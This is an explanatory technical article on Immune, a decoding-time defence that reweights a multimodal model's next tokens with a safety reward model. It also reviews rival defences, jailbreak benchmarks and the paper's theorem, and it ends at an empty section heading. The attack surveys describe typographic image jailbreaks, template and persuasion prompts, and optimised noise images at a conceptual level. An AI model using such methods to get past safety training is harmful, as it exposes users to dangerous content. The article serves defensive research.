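# Immune: defending multimodal language models against jailbreaks while they generate

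## Jailbreaks through images and the defences that need no retraining

Immune defends multimodal language models, which take images as well as text and answer in text, against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input, here an image with a text prompt, designed to make a safety-trained model give a harmful answer. Developers can harden a model against jailbreaks by training it further, but Immune leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged and steers the model while it writes. Researchers call this approach inference-time alignment.

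### From an image to an answer

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of most open multimodal models. A vision encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors. An adapter then projects those vectors into the space in which a language model represents text. In LLaVA, an open model used throughout this research, the adapter is a small neural network. Finally, the language model processes the image vectors and the prompt's tokens, which are words or pieces of words, as one sequence. Unlike the tokens, the image vectors need not match any word.

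The language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token, either the likeliest or by a weighted random draw, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. If x stands for the image and prompt, and y for an answer of T tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

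$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the opening words strongly influence the rest of the answer. A model usually refuses after opening with an apology and helps after opening with agreement. Because the model generates one token at a time, a defence can also intervene at each token.

Safety training changes these probabilities by changing the model's weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Preference training, best known in the form of direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred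 answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. Both methods make refusals more likely after harmful requests, but neither adds a rule for the model to apply when it answers. The weights stay fixed after training, so whether the model refuses a new kind of harmful request depends on how well its training generalises.

### Why an image weakens safety learned on text

Developers usually attach a vision encoder to a language model that already has safety training. They first train the adapter only to predict captions for pictures, while the vision encoder and language model stay frozen. They then fine-tune the model on visual questions and instructions. A model can go through both stages without seeing a harmful request paired with a picture.

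In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2025), Liu, Shang and colleagues measured how adding an image affects a model's safety. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 1,110 malicious questions, each with a harmless picture that wasn't needed to understand the question, and the model answered unsafely 61.53% of the time. Without pictures, the rate was 1.91%. With a blank image, it was 56.87%.

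Their explanation is a gap between the model's representations of images and of text. When they plotted the model's hidden states (the vectors it computes on the way to the next token), inputs with an image and inputs without one formed clearly separate groups. The language model had learned to refuse in the region where text-only inputs lie, and the image moved the input out of that region. The plot alone can't show that this shift causes the harm, but they also tried reversing the shift. They estimated its direction by comparing hidden states with and without a meaningless image, then moved the hidden states back along it. This lowered the unsafe rate to as little as 3.15%, without any training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the same gap, which they say blurs a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that is sharp in text-only models.

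Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between the size of the gap and the rate of unsafe answers, but they compared only a handful of open models, too few to establish much. Their stronger evidence is that training adapters to produce a smaller gap reduced unsafe answers by up to 16.3%. In *ETA*, Ding, Li and Zhang suggest a related explanation, that images get past safety training because their vectors are continuous, while the training works on discrete word tokens. Replacing each image vector with the nearest word token lowered the unsafe rate from 46.04% to 39.25%, a smaller drop than one would expect if continuity were the main cause.

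It is less clear that any image will work. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, also tested LLaVA-1.5 with irrelevant pictures, and found attack success of only about 5.1% on questions about illegal activity and 2.3% on hate speech. The rate rose sharply only when the picture matched the question. The two experiments used different questions and scored answers differently: Liu, Shang and colleagues counted only refusals as safe, whereas Liu, Zhu and colleagues also counted irrelevant answers as safe. The 61.53% therefore probably overstates how often the model gave real help. But the text-only runs were scored the same way, so the scoring can't explain the whole difference between 61.53% and 1.91%.

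### The attacks

Some attacks on multimodal models put the harmful content in an image, so the typed prompt looks harmless by itself. In a typographic attack, the attacker writes the harmful request as text inside an image and types a prompt asking the model to continue from what it sees. FigStep is the standard example. A similar attack uses an image that depicts the subject of the harmful question, and the typed prompt refers to the image instead of using the dangerous word.

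Other attacks rely on the text of the prompt. The attacker takes a manipulative text that already breaks text-only models and adds an image, which may be a photograph, a blank or random noise. The image contributes little. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailBreakV*, found that such prompts succeeded against LLaVA-1.5-7B between 59.9% and 63.2% of the time, depending on which of four kinds of image was used. The average success rate was 50.5% across ten multimodal models, and 68.7% against the language models inside them, tested without images. A defence that only inspects images would therefore miss many jailbreaks.

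Unlike random noise, optimised noise is designed to produce a harmful answer. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the probability of that answer, and adjust the pixels step by step until it becomes likely. The result may look like faint or meaningless speckle to a person. This attack generally requires access to the weights of the target or of a similar model, and the weights of open models are publicly available.

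### The tests

The FigStep test set holds 500 harmful questions on 10 topics, with the text drawn into images.

MM-SafetyBench is larger and covers 13 categories. Liu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,680 questions, took the key phrase from each, and made three images per phrase: one from the image generator Stable Diffusion, one showing the phrase as plain typography, and one combining the two. That gives 5,040 pairs of image and text. In eight categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm, an answer is unsafe if it contains harmful content. In the two political categories, it is unsafe if the model gives a political opinion. In law, finance and health, an answer counts as a successful attack unless the model says it is not qualified and warns about risk. Under these rules, LLaVA-1.5-7B was counted as failing 92.16% of the financial questions even with no image and no jailbreak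 attempt. For illegal activity, the combined image raised the attack success rate from 5.25% to 77.32%. That increase is much better evidence about jailbreaks than the financial result, but an average over all 13 categories mixes the two.

JailBreakV-28K starts from 2,000 harmful requests. Luo and colleagues ran several known text attacks on eight language models, collected 89,940 jailbreak prompts, and kept the 5,000 that broke the most models. The prompts are of three types. Template prompts wrap the request in a ready-made text, such as a role for the model to play, or add a computed string of characters. Persuasion prompts rephrase the request using human persuasion techniques, and logic prompts disguise it with veiled wording or roundabout reasoning. Each prompt appears four times, with a natural photograph, a generated image, random noise or a blank image, which makes 20,000 cases.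 Another 8,000 use FigStep and the image attacks from MM-SafetyBench.

Most of the prompts must be templates. LLaVA-1.5-7B's overall rate with natural photographs was 60.3%, close to its 62.9% on template prompts, even though its rate on persuasion prompts was only 26.3%. An average that weights the three prompt types equally will therefore differ from an average over all the prompts.

MM-Vet measures whether a model can still do ordinary visual work once a defence is in place. It has 218 questions about pictures, with free-form answers graded by GPT-4, and covers recognition, knowledge, reading text in images, spatial awareness, language generation and mathematics. Because the questions are everyday ones, a defended model could score well and still be prone to over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) when a request merely sounds dangerous.

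All of these tests date from 2023 or 2024, and Immune's experiments used open models of the same period, such as LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. More recently, in *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined 272 harmful aims with six prompt styles, five kinds of image and two ways of delivering the instruction, typed or drawn, and ran all 16,320 combinations on 16 models. Jailbreaks remain a problem, with average attack success ranging from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 was also the judge, so its own score should be treated with some caution. The wording of the prompt made the most difference. Text drawn in an image was not consistently more dangerous than the same text typed, so the typographic trick that worked so well on LLaVA-1.5 has lost some of its advantage.

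### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the percentage of jailbreak attempts that a judge marks as having drawn a harmful answer. For N attempts,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{the judge marks answer } i \text{ as harmful}]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The judge is usually another model. Luo and colleagues used Llama Guard, a safety classifier that Meta built from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Liu, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4, after three engineers had reviewed answers by hand and found its verdicts about as good as their own. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 rate harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as a success.

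Attack success rates depend heavily on the questions, the judge and the judge's instructions, so rates from different papers are comparable only if all three match. In MM-SafetyBench, images combining a picture with typography succeeded against LLaVA-1.5-7B 72.14% of the time. The rate was 20.1% when Luo and colleagues used the same technique with their own questions and judge.

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it fails to understand the request. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found models that looked safe because they misread the text in the image or described the picture when asked for something else. They suggest also reporting the refusal rate, since a model that understands harmful requests and declines them should have low attack success and high refusals. None of the 12 models they tested had both. A low attack success rate is similarly ambiguous for any defence that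 disrupts the model's writing, because garbled answers are harmless too. This is the main reason to read attack success alongside a measure of ability such as MM-Vet.

### Defences that leave the weights alone

The simplest defence is to add a fixed warning to the user's query. FigStep proposes one that tells the model to check the image for text and not to assist if that text contains harmful instructions. AdaShield puts a longer defence prompt before the query. It tells the model to look for text or objects that suggest something harmful, to consider the image and the request together, and to answer "I am sorry" if the content is dangerous. To guard against over-refusal, it also tells the model to carry out the instruction as usual otherwise.

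Both prompts depend on the model detecting the danger and following the warning. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that a similar one-sentence warning had a large effect on LLaVA-1.5 but smaller effects on other models. They attributed the difference to the other models being worse at following instructions.

CoCA, short for Constitutional Calibration, works on the token scores instead. At every step it runs the model twice on the same image and query, once with a written safety rule in the prompt and once without. It amplifies the difference between the two sets of scores and adds it to the scores before softmax. If the rule raises the score of "Sorry" by 1 and the amplification factor is 2, "Sorry" gains 2. This strengthens the rule's existing effect on the model, which helps when that effect is weak but sound. If the model doesn't connect the rule with the request, there is nothing useful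 to amplify. Running the model twice also takes more time.

ETA ("evaluating then aligning"; Ding and colleagues, ICLR 2025) checks both the input image and the model's answer for safety, and corrects the answer only if the checks find a problem. It starts the corrected answer with a fixed phrase that pushes it towards safety, then generates several candidates for each sentence and keeps the one that scores best on harmlessness and helpfulness. If the checks are accurate, ETA leaves most answers to harmless requests unchanged. In *GuardAlign*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that such defences are generally weak because image checks make mistakes in complex scenes and the opening safety phrase has an unstable influence as the answer goes on.

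*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, a CVPR 2026 paper, raises a more basic objection to this whole family of defences. It argues that extra steps at inference do poorly against optimised noise when the attacker has the model's weights, and it proposes retraining the model against such noise. That is not much help to anyone who can't afford to retrain their model, but the objection is a good reason to test defences against this kind of attack.

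Ten authors wrote *Immune*, and its project page lists the universities of Maryland, Princeton, Colorado Boulder and Central Florida and the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. They posted it online on 27 November 2024 (*Immune*, 2024) and published the conference version at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2025 (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025). The abstract's wording became more modest, from "provable guarantees against jailbreaks" on the project page to "insights on why it improves safety" in the conference version.

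Immune protects a safety-trained multimodal model, called the base model, while it generates an answer. It scores the most likely next tokens using a safety reward model, a separate model that gives safer answers to a prompt higher scores. It then shifts the probabilities towards tokens expected to lead to a safer answer, while staying fairly close to what the base model would have written.

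## How Immune chooses each token

Immune steps in after the base model has computed its probabilities and before the software picks a token. Ghosal and colleagues set it out as a loop that runs once per token:

1. The base model processes the image, the prompt and the answer so far, and the software keeps the k likeliest next tokens.
2. For each of these candidates, the software uses the safety reward model to estimate Q, the safety reward of the finished answer if it continues with that token.
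3. It divides Q by a setting called α (alpha) and adds the result to the logarithm of the token's probability.
4. A softmax turns the k sums back into probabilities.
5. The software draws a token from the new probabilities, appends it to the answer and starts again.

Let s stand for the image, prompt and answer so far, π(z | s) for the base model's probability of candidate z, and V for the set of k candidates. Adding Q/α to a log-probability is the same as multiplying the probability by e to the power Q/α, so the new probability is

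$$f(z \mid s) = \frac{\pi(z \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,z)/\alpha}}{\sum_{z' \in V} \pi(z' \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,z')/\alpha}}$$

Immune is a form of controlled decoding, which steers the choice of each token using an estimate of how good the finished answer will be. A baseline in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses nearly the same rule, with λ in place of 1/α.

Only differences in Q matter, because adding the same number to every Q multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Immune can therefore leave harmless answers mostly unchanged. If someone asks for a pancake recipe, every likely next token leads to a safe answer, so the Q values are about equal and the candidates keep their relative probabilities. The only change is that tokens outside the top k can no longer appear.

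### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a jailbreak has made the base model likely to comply, and the three candidates for the first token are "Sure", "Sorry" and "The".

| Token | Base probability | Q | New probability, α = 1 | New probability, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | −2 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| "Sorry" | 0.10 | +2 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| "The" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

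With α = 1, the probability of "Sure" is multiplied by e⁻² (about 0.135) and falls to 0.095, "Sorry" is multiplied by e² (about 7.39) and rises to 0.739, and "The" stays at 0.20. These add up to 1.034, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities. With α = 4, the multipliers are 0.61 and 1.65, so "Sure" remains the most likely token even though the reward model gives it the same score.

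Even with α = 1, a random draw would pick "Sure" about one time in eleven. Immune would then score the candidates for each later token, so it would have further chances to steer the answer toward a safe one.

### What the rule optimises

A designer wants safe answers but doesn't want to spoil the model's writing. One way to combine the two aims is to look for the probabilities p that maximise the expected safety reward minus α times the KL divergence from the base model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and is zero when they are the same. The quantity to maximise is

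$$J(p) = \sum_{z \in V} p(z)\,Q(s,z) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{z \in V} p(z) \log \frac{p(z)}{\pi(z \mid s)}$$

(If the k base probabilities don't add up to 1, rescaling them changes J only by a constant.) Call the denominator in the formula for f Z. Taking logarithms of that formula gives Q/α = log f − log π + log Z, and substituting this into J gives

$$J(p) = \alpha \log Z \;-\; \alpha \sum_{z \in V} p(z) \log \frac{p(z)}{f(z \mid s)}$$

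The term α log Z doesn't depend on p. The sum is the KL divergence of p from f, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals f. So J is largest when p = f, which is Immune's rule.

We can check this on the example with α = 1. The base model's probabilities have an expected reward of −1.2 and no divergence, so J = −1.2. Always choosing "Sorry" has a reward of 2 but a divergence of 2.30, so J = −0.30. Immune's probabilities have an expected reward of 1.246 and a divergence of 1.213, so J is about 0.03, which is higher than both other values.

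The rule is provably optimal for one token at a time, given Q, but that doesn't make the whole answer optimal. Q describes what happens if the base model writes the rest unaided, whereas Immune keeps steering. For example, the token "The" might have a Q of 0 because the base model would often go on to comply, but the expected result is better than that if Immune guides the following tokens.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), by Mudgal and colleagues, also describes an alternative to token-by-token control that generates several continuations, each a block of tokens long, and keeps the one with the best score. They observe that best-of-K, which generates K complete answers and keeps the best, often gets more reward for the same KL divergence than methods designed to optimise that trade-off directly.

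### Choosing a reward model

Immune can use any off-the-shelf safety reward model, so its standard of safety is whatever that model has learned. If the reward model is wrong, Immune steers just as strongly in the wrong direction. If the Q values of "Sure" and "Sorry" in the example were swapped, Immune with α = 1 would raise the probability of "Sure" from 0.70 to 0.96. A milder error, scoring refusals above helpful answers to harmless questions, would lead to over-refusal.

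*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how ten open reward models rank single tokens as answers to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. These were general preference models, and dedicated safety models may be more consistent. But the test resembles how Immune uses a reward model at the start of an answer, when the answer is one token long.

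It also matters whether the reward model takes the image as input. In the equations it does, since the reward depends on the whole input, but in practice many reward models take only text. In a typographic attack the typed prompt looks harmless, so a text-only reward model has to detect the danger from the answer. It may do so once the answer describes something dangerous, but the opening words, where a refusal usually begins, give it much less evidence. The reward model's inputs are therefore worth checking first when setting up Immune against image attacks.

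Ghosal and colleagues normally use an external safety reward model. For one comparison, with a version of Qwen-VL that had been through direct preference optimisation, they used that trained model's implicit reward instead:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}$$

An answer's implicit reward is high if training made the answer more likely, and the constant β sets its scale. Qwen-VL takes images, so this reward can reflect the image as well as the text.

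### Scoring an unfinished answer

Most reward models learn from complete answers, but Immune needs a score when the answer has barely started. The most direct way to estimate Q would be to have the base model finish the answer from each candidate token, then score the results and average the scores. For an answer of 100 tokens with k = 10, that means at least 1,000 continuations. Immune's running times, given below, are far too short for this, so in practice it must estimate Q with less computation.

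Mudgal and colleagues use a prefix scorer, a model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer and needs one call per token. *Transfer Q Star* (2024), by Chakraborty and colleagues, estimates Q from how an already aligned model would continue the answer, which should be closer to how a steered answer ends. Ghosal and colleagues tried both methods on Qwen-VL, and the attack success rate differed between them.

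A cruder shortcut is to score the unfinished answer with the reward model as if it were complete. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes a reimplementation of Immune that works similarly, with GPT-4o scoring the partial answers.

This shortcut can fail badly for ordinary reward models. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models in the standard way, using only the score at the last token, and tested how often they identified the better of two answers. The model built on Llama 3.1 8B was right 92.6% of the time with whole answers but 51.1% with only the first halves, barely better than guessing. Across seven models of different sizes, accuracy on first halves ranged from 48.0% to 60.1%.

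The scores also jumped from one token to the next, typically by about 3 points for the same Llama model. If noise caused a gap that large between the scores of two of Immune's candidates, it would shift the odds between them by a factor of 20 at α = 1. Reward models use different scales, so that figure won't carry over exactly.

Nikulkov also proposes a remedy that adds two terms to the training objective. One pulls each intermediate score towards the final score, and the other discourages jumps in the score. These terms raised the Llama model's accuracy on first halves to 84.7% and left its accuracy on whole answers at 92.5%. Training in the style of direct preference optimisation, which yields an implicit reward like the one in the Qwen-VL comparison, reached 79.8% on first halves but only 84.4% on whole answers.

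These tests used general preference data. Safety may well be easier than general preference to judge early in an answer, since an apology suggests a refusal and an enthusiastic "Sure" suggests compliance. Still, a reward model that is accurate on complete answers may not work inside Immune, so it is worth testing a candidate on answers cut off partway.

### Choosing k and α

Ghosal and colleagues tried combinations of k and α on LLaVA-1.5, measuring attack success and the MM-Vet score, and found that k = 10 and α = 1.0 worked best.

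Immune never chooses a token outside the top k, however safe that token is. If k = 10 and the jailbreak has pushed every refusal token below tenth place, Immune can't choose any of them, whereas the base model, sampling from its full vocabulary, would still have a small chance of refusing. The answer can still begin neutrally and lead to a refusal later, but only if the reward model rates that opening above the harmful ones.

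*DIESEL* (2024), another method that reranks the most likely tokens for safety, has the same trade-off. If k is small, most of the candidates may be unsafe. Increasing k takes more computation because each candidate has to be scored, and it also admits less fluent tokens, which a strong safety reward could then promote.

If α is too large, an unlikely token may not be chosen even when it is among the candidates. A token with a probability of 0.001 overtakes one at 0.70 only if its Q is higher by more than 6.55 times α. That is already a large gap in reward when α = 1, and it is more than 26 when α = 4.

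The best α depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, because the rule uses only the ratio Q/α. If one reward model's scores are twice as spread out as another's, α must be twice as large to have the same effect. Standard reward training doesn't fix a common scale, so α = 1.0 is a sensible starting point for the reward model that Ghosal and colleagues used, but it could make the influence of another reward model much too strong or too weak. Anyone who changes the reward model should tune α again, on harmless requests as well as jailbreaks.

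### Time per answer

Ghosal and colleagues timed each defence over 100 prompts, on the same hardware, with these average times per answer in seconds:

| Defence | Qwen-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.91 | 3.48 | 3.52 | 24.56 |
| AdaShield | 2.01 | 3.58 | 3.62 | 24.92 |
| Immune | 4.57 | 4.93 | 4.98 | 27.90 |
| CoCA | 7.43 | 7.01 | 7.02 | 37.86 |

Immune takes about 42% longer than no defence on the two LLaVA models and 14% longer on MiniGPT-4-13B, but 2.4 times as long on Qwen-VL. The relative slowdown is largest where the base model is fast, which is a drawback for anyone adding Immune to a well-optimised system. AdaShield adds almost no time because it only lengthens the prompt. CoCA, which runs the base model twice per token, is slower than Immune on all four models.

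Seconds per answer also depend on the answer's length. Refusals are usually short, so a defence that refuses more often can look faster than it is per token. The times also don't measure memory use, and Immune has to load a separate reward model alongside the base model.

### Safety signals from the model itself

Two methods from 2026 don't use an external reward model. They rely on evidence that a jailbroken model's internal states or probabilities still differ between harmful and harmless content, even while the model is producing harmful content.

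*SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe, a small linear classifier, on the base model's hidden states, which takes about two minutes. At each step, the base model computes the hidden state that would follow each of the top k tokens, and the probe scores those states. SafeSteer then samples a token using only the probe's scores, whereas Immune also keeps the base model's probabilities in the sum. In the invented example, SafeSteer's method would give "Sorry" a probability of 0.87 instead of Immune's 0.71.

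SafeSteer also tries to handle refusal tokens that fall outside the top k. When the probe classifies an input as harmful, the method adds a vector to the hidden state before the first token. The vector comes from the average difference between harmful requests made through images and those made in text, and it is meant to bring the refusals the model learned for text back among the candidates. Zeng and colleagues concede that the correction is only gradual if none of the candidates is safe.

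On Qwen2.5-VL, SafeSteer cut attack success on FigStep from 35.2% to 1.8%. On the older LLaVA-1.5, the drop was only from 42.8% to 23.4%, probably because that model had learned less about safety for the probe to use. An external reward model could help more there, since it doesn't depend on what the base model has learned about harm. SafeSteer also lowered Qwen2.5-VL's MM-Vet score from 57.5 to 52.2. That result may make SafeSteer look better than it is, because Zeng and colleagues used 200 of the test's 218 questions as the harmless examples in their pilot study. If they trained the probe on the same examples, its training data included most of the test.

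SafeSteer slowed Qwen2.5-VL by about 5%, from 97.89 to 92.97 tokens per second. Applying the probe to more steps added little safety, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to refusals appearing in the first few tokens. Immune might save time in the same way by steering only the start of an answer, but it would then miss answers that turn harmful later.

SafeProbing is designed to catch those. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the base model write normally but interrupt it at randomly chosen steps. At each check, they add the words "Note that this is" to a copy of the text and measure the probability the model assigns to the continuation "illegal and unethical". If the probability is high enough, they stop the answer and return a fixed refusal. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the model does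 the checking, although the original model also works fairly well. The refusal comes from outside the model, so this method can refuse even when no refusal token is in the top k. However, a false alarm makes the user lose the whole answer.

The timing of the checks mattered a great deal. In one example about identity theft, the model assigned the disclaimer a low probability after the introduction, a very high one in the middle of the harmful instructions, and a low one again after a responsible-sounding conclusion. Against one strong attack on Qwen2.5-7B, a text model, checking only the finished answer gave a safe result 28.8% of the time, barely above the 26.7% with no defence. Checking 5% of the steps raised that to 93.1%. This is good evidence for intervening during generation, as Immune does, rather than after it.

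SafeProbing made Qwen2.5-7B 1.12 times slower when it checked 5% of the steps and 1.48 times slower when it checked 20%. SafeSteer and SafeProbing at 5% both slowed their models less than Immune slowed any of its four. At 20%, SafeProbing's slowdown was larger than Immune's on three of the four. The three teams used different base models and prompts, and SafeProbing's times are for text alone, so these results don't show which method would be fastest on the same system.

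For images, Zhao and colleagues tested only whether the signal separates harmful answers from harmless ones. On average, it did so on all three multimodal models. But their text threshold would have missed more than a tenth of the FigStep answers on Qwen2.5-VL, so it would need resetting for each model. They did not report how many image jailbreaks the complete defence stops.

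## What the theorem proves about safety training and decoding

Ghosal and colleagues support Immune with a mathematical argument as well as experiments. They argue that safety training prepares a model for ordinary prompts, but an attacker can choose other prompts, so a defence should also act while the model answers. Their Theorem 1 proves a limit on how much safety a model steered by Immune can lose under attack.

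### Ordinary prompts and the attacker's prompts

Let p₀ be the distribution of ordinary prompts, the ways people would normally word a request. The attacker draws prompts from another distribution, p_adv, which makes the reward low but pays a penalty for moving away from p₀. It is the distribution p that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim p}[R(q)] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here 𝔼 means an average, R(q) is the safety reward associated with prompt q, and β is the weight of the penalty. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the implicit reward.) A small β leaves the attacker almost free, and a large one keeps the attack close to ordinary prompts. The solution has the same form as Immune's rule with the sign reversed:

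$$p_{\text{adv}}(q) = \frac{p_0(q)\, e^{-R(q)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that 80% of ordinary prompts are plain requests with a reward of 1, and 20% are disguised requests with a reward of 0. With β = 4, the attacker disguises the request 24% of the time. With β = 0.5, that rises to 65%. The model's weights are the same in both cases, but it meets its weak spot far more often.

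This is a good argument against training only on ordinary prompts, but a weaker one against training in general, because developers can also train on attacks, as *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* proposes. The argument also applies to Immune's reward model, which was trained on a limited set of prompts and could be wrong about an unfamiliar attack. The theorem excludes this possibility by assuming that R is the true measure of safety.

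### The theorem and its proof

Let π* be the safest policy, the way of answering that earns the highest expected safety reward. As before, π is the base model and f is the base model steered by Immune. The theorem concerns the gap between π* on ordinary prompts and Immune on the attacker's prompts:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0,\, y \sim \pi^*}[R(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{adv}},\, y \sim f}[R(x,y)]$$

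Writing R̄ for the mean reward under p₀, and R_min and R_max for the lowest and highest rewards, Theorem 1 is

$$\Delta \;\le\; R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{2\beta}} \;+\; \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$$

The proof adds and subtracts π*'s reward on the attacker's prompts. This splits the gap into two terms. The prompt term is the drop in π*'s reward when the prompts change, and the decoding term is the difference between π*'s reward and Immune's on the same attack prompts.

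The bound on the prompt term takes three steps:

1. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, changing the prompts lowers the average reward of π* by at most R_max times the total variation distance between p₀ and p_adv.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the total variation distance to √(KL/2).
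3. Taking logarithms of the attacker's formula gives KL(p₀‖p_adv) = R̄/β + log Z. Z is the average of e^(−R/β) under p₀, and no reward is below R_min, so log Z is at most −R_min/β. The divergence is therefore at most (R̄ − R_min)/β.

If rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.8 and a minimum of 0, the bound on the prompt term is 0.89 at β = 0.5 and 0.32 at β = 4.

For the decoding term, the proof takes f to be the policy that maximises expected reward minus α times the KL divergence from the base model. No other policy can score higher on that objective, including π*, so on the attacker's prompts

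$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{f}[R] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(f\|\pi)$$

Moving the terms around and dropping −α KL(f‖π), which is never positive, leaves a gap of at most α KL(π*‖π).

The decoding term closely follows an earlier result in *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), which shares six of its seven authors with *Immune*. *Transfer Q* showed that the gap to the best policy is at most a penalty weight times the best policy's divergence from the base model. *Immune* adds the attacker who changes the prompts.

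### What the prompt term leaves out

Immune's policy f doesn't appear in the prompt term. That term would be the same with any other defence or with none, so it can't explain why Immune works.

The bound is also loose. In the example with plain and disguised requests, the total variation distance is 0.45 at β = 0.5 and 0.04 at β = 4, so the most that π* could lose is about half the bound at β = 0.5 and an eighth of the bound at β = 4. The real loss from a change of wording is zero if π* refuses every harmful request however it is worded.

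A more serious problem is that the prompt term is informative only against a weak attacker. When rewards run from 0 to 1, a bound of 1 or more gives no information, and the prompt term is below 1 only if (R̄ − R_min)/β is less than 2. The attacker's formula can multiply the probability of a prompt by at most e^((R̄ − R_min)/β). The prompt term is therefore informative only if the attacker makes no prompt more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely as it is in ordinary use.

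Real jailbreaks go far beyond that. Suppose an attacker always sends the same prompt, which makes up one in a million ordinary prompts. With a mean reward of 0.8, β would have to be 0.058 or less, and the bound would be at least 2.6. Ghosal and colleagues note that β can't be too small, or the prompts would stop making sense. That is reasonable for text, but an image of optimised noise doesn't need to make sense to a person.

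The first step of the proof also has a gap: it assumes only that rewards have an upper limit, but it needs a lower limit too. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* gives the logarithm of the probability that an answer is safe as an example of a reward, which has a maximum of 0 and no lower limit. Setting R_max to 0 would make the prompt term zero and wrongly imply that no attack could do any harm. Replacing R_max with the range R_max − R_min easily repairs the proof, but the repaired bound is useful only if that range is modest.

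### When the decoding term is small

Ghosal and colleagues describe KL(π*‖π) as "very small or even closer to zero", reasoning that safety training has already brought the base model close to π*. This is hard to reconcile with their premise that safety training fails on the attacker's prompts, because the theorem measures the divergence on those same prompts.

If π* always refuses and the base model refuses with probability p, the divergence is at least −log p. For a base model that refuses 90% of the time, the divergence can be as low as 0.11. If a jailbreak lowers the refusal rate to 1%, the divergence is at least 4.6. With rewards from 0 to 1, the theorem's bound then rules out nothing at α = 1, and α would have to be below 0.22 for that to change.

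In this case the actual gap is large too. If refusals have a reward of 1 and harmful answers 0, the best policy for α = 1 raises the refusal rate only from 1% to 2.7%, while the best policy for α = 0.1 raises it to 99.6%. So the theorem does capture how Immune's ability to rescue a badly jailbroken model depends on the size of α relative to the reward scale.

The proof also needs f to be optimal over whole answers, while Immune optimises one token at a time. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* explains that methods of this kind work token by token because the exact whole-answer solution needs a sum over every possible answer. But optimising by token can break the bound, even with perfect estimates of Q. Suppose the base model opens with token A or B equally often. After B, every answer has a reward of 0.5. After A, one answer in a hundred has a reward of 1 and the rest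 have 0. The safest policy picks A and then the good answer, which gives a divergence from the base model of log 200, or 5.3. With α = 0.05, the theorem limits the decoding gap to 0.26. But if Q describes what happens when the base model finishes the answer, A has a Q of 0.01 and B has 0.5, so Immune nearly always picks B and the gap is 0.5.

Chakraborty and colleagues estimate Q from a better-aligned model because this reduces the problem, but errors in the estimate still matter. *Value-Filtered Decoding* shows that if every estimate of Q is within η of its true value, the errors can move at most tanh(η/2α) of the probability from some tokens to others. With α = 1, that limit is 5% for η = 0.1 and 64% for η = 1.5. The theorem also doesn't account for the top-k cut, which may exclude every token that π* would use.

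A more modest result would better explain why Immune helps. Giving extra weight to tokens with a higher Q never lowers the average Q at that step. If the Q values are exact for the base model and there is no top-k cut, working backwards from the last token shows that the steered model's expected safety reward is at least as high as the base model's. This holds for any prompt, including a jailbreak, though the improvement may be tiny.

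Given all these conditions, Ghosal and colleagues were right to drop the earlier promise of "provable guarantees" from their conference abstract.

### What steering does to safe answers

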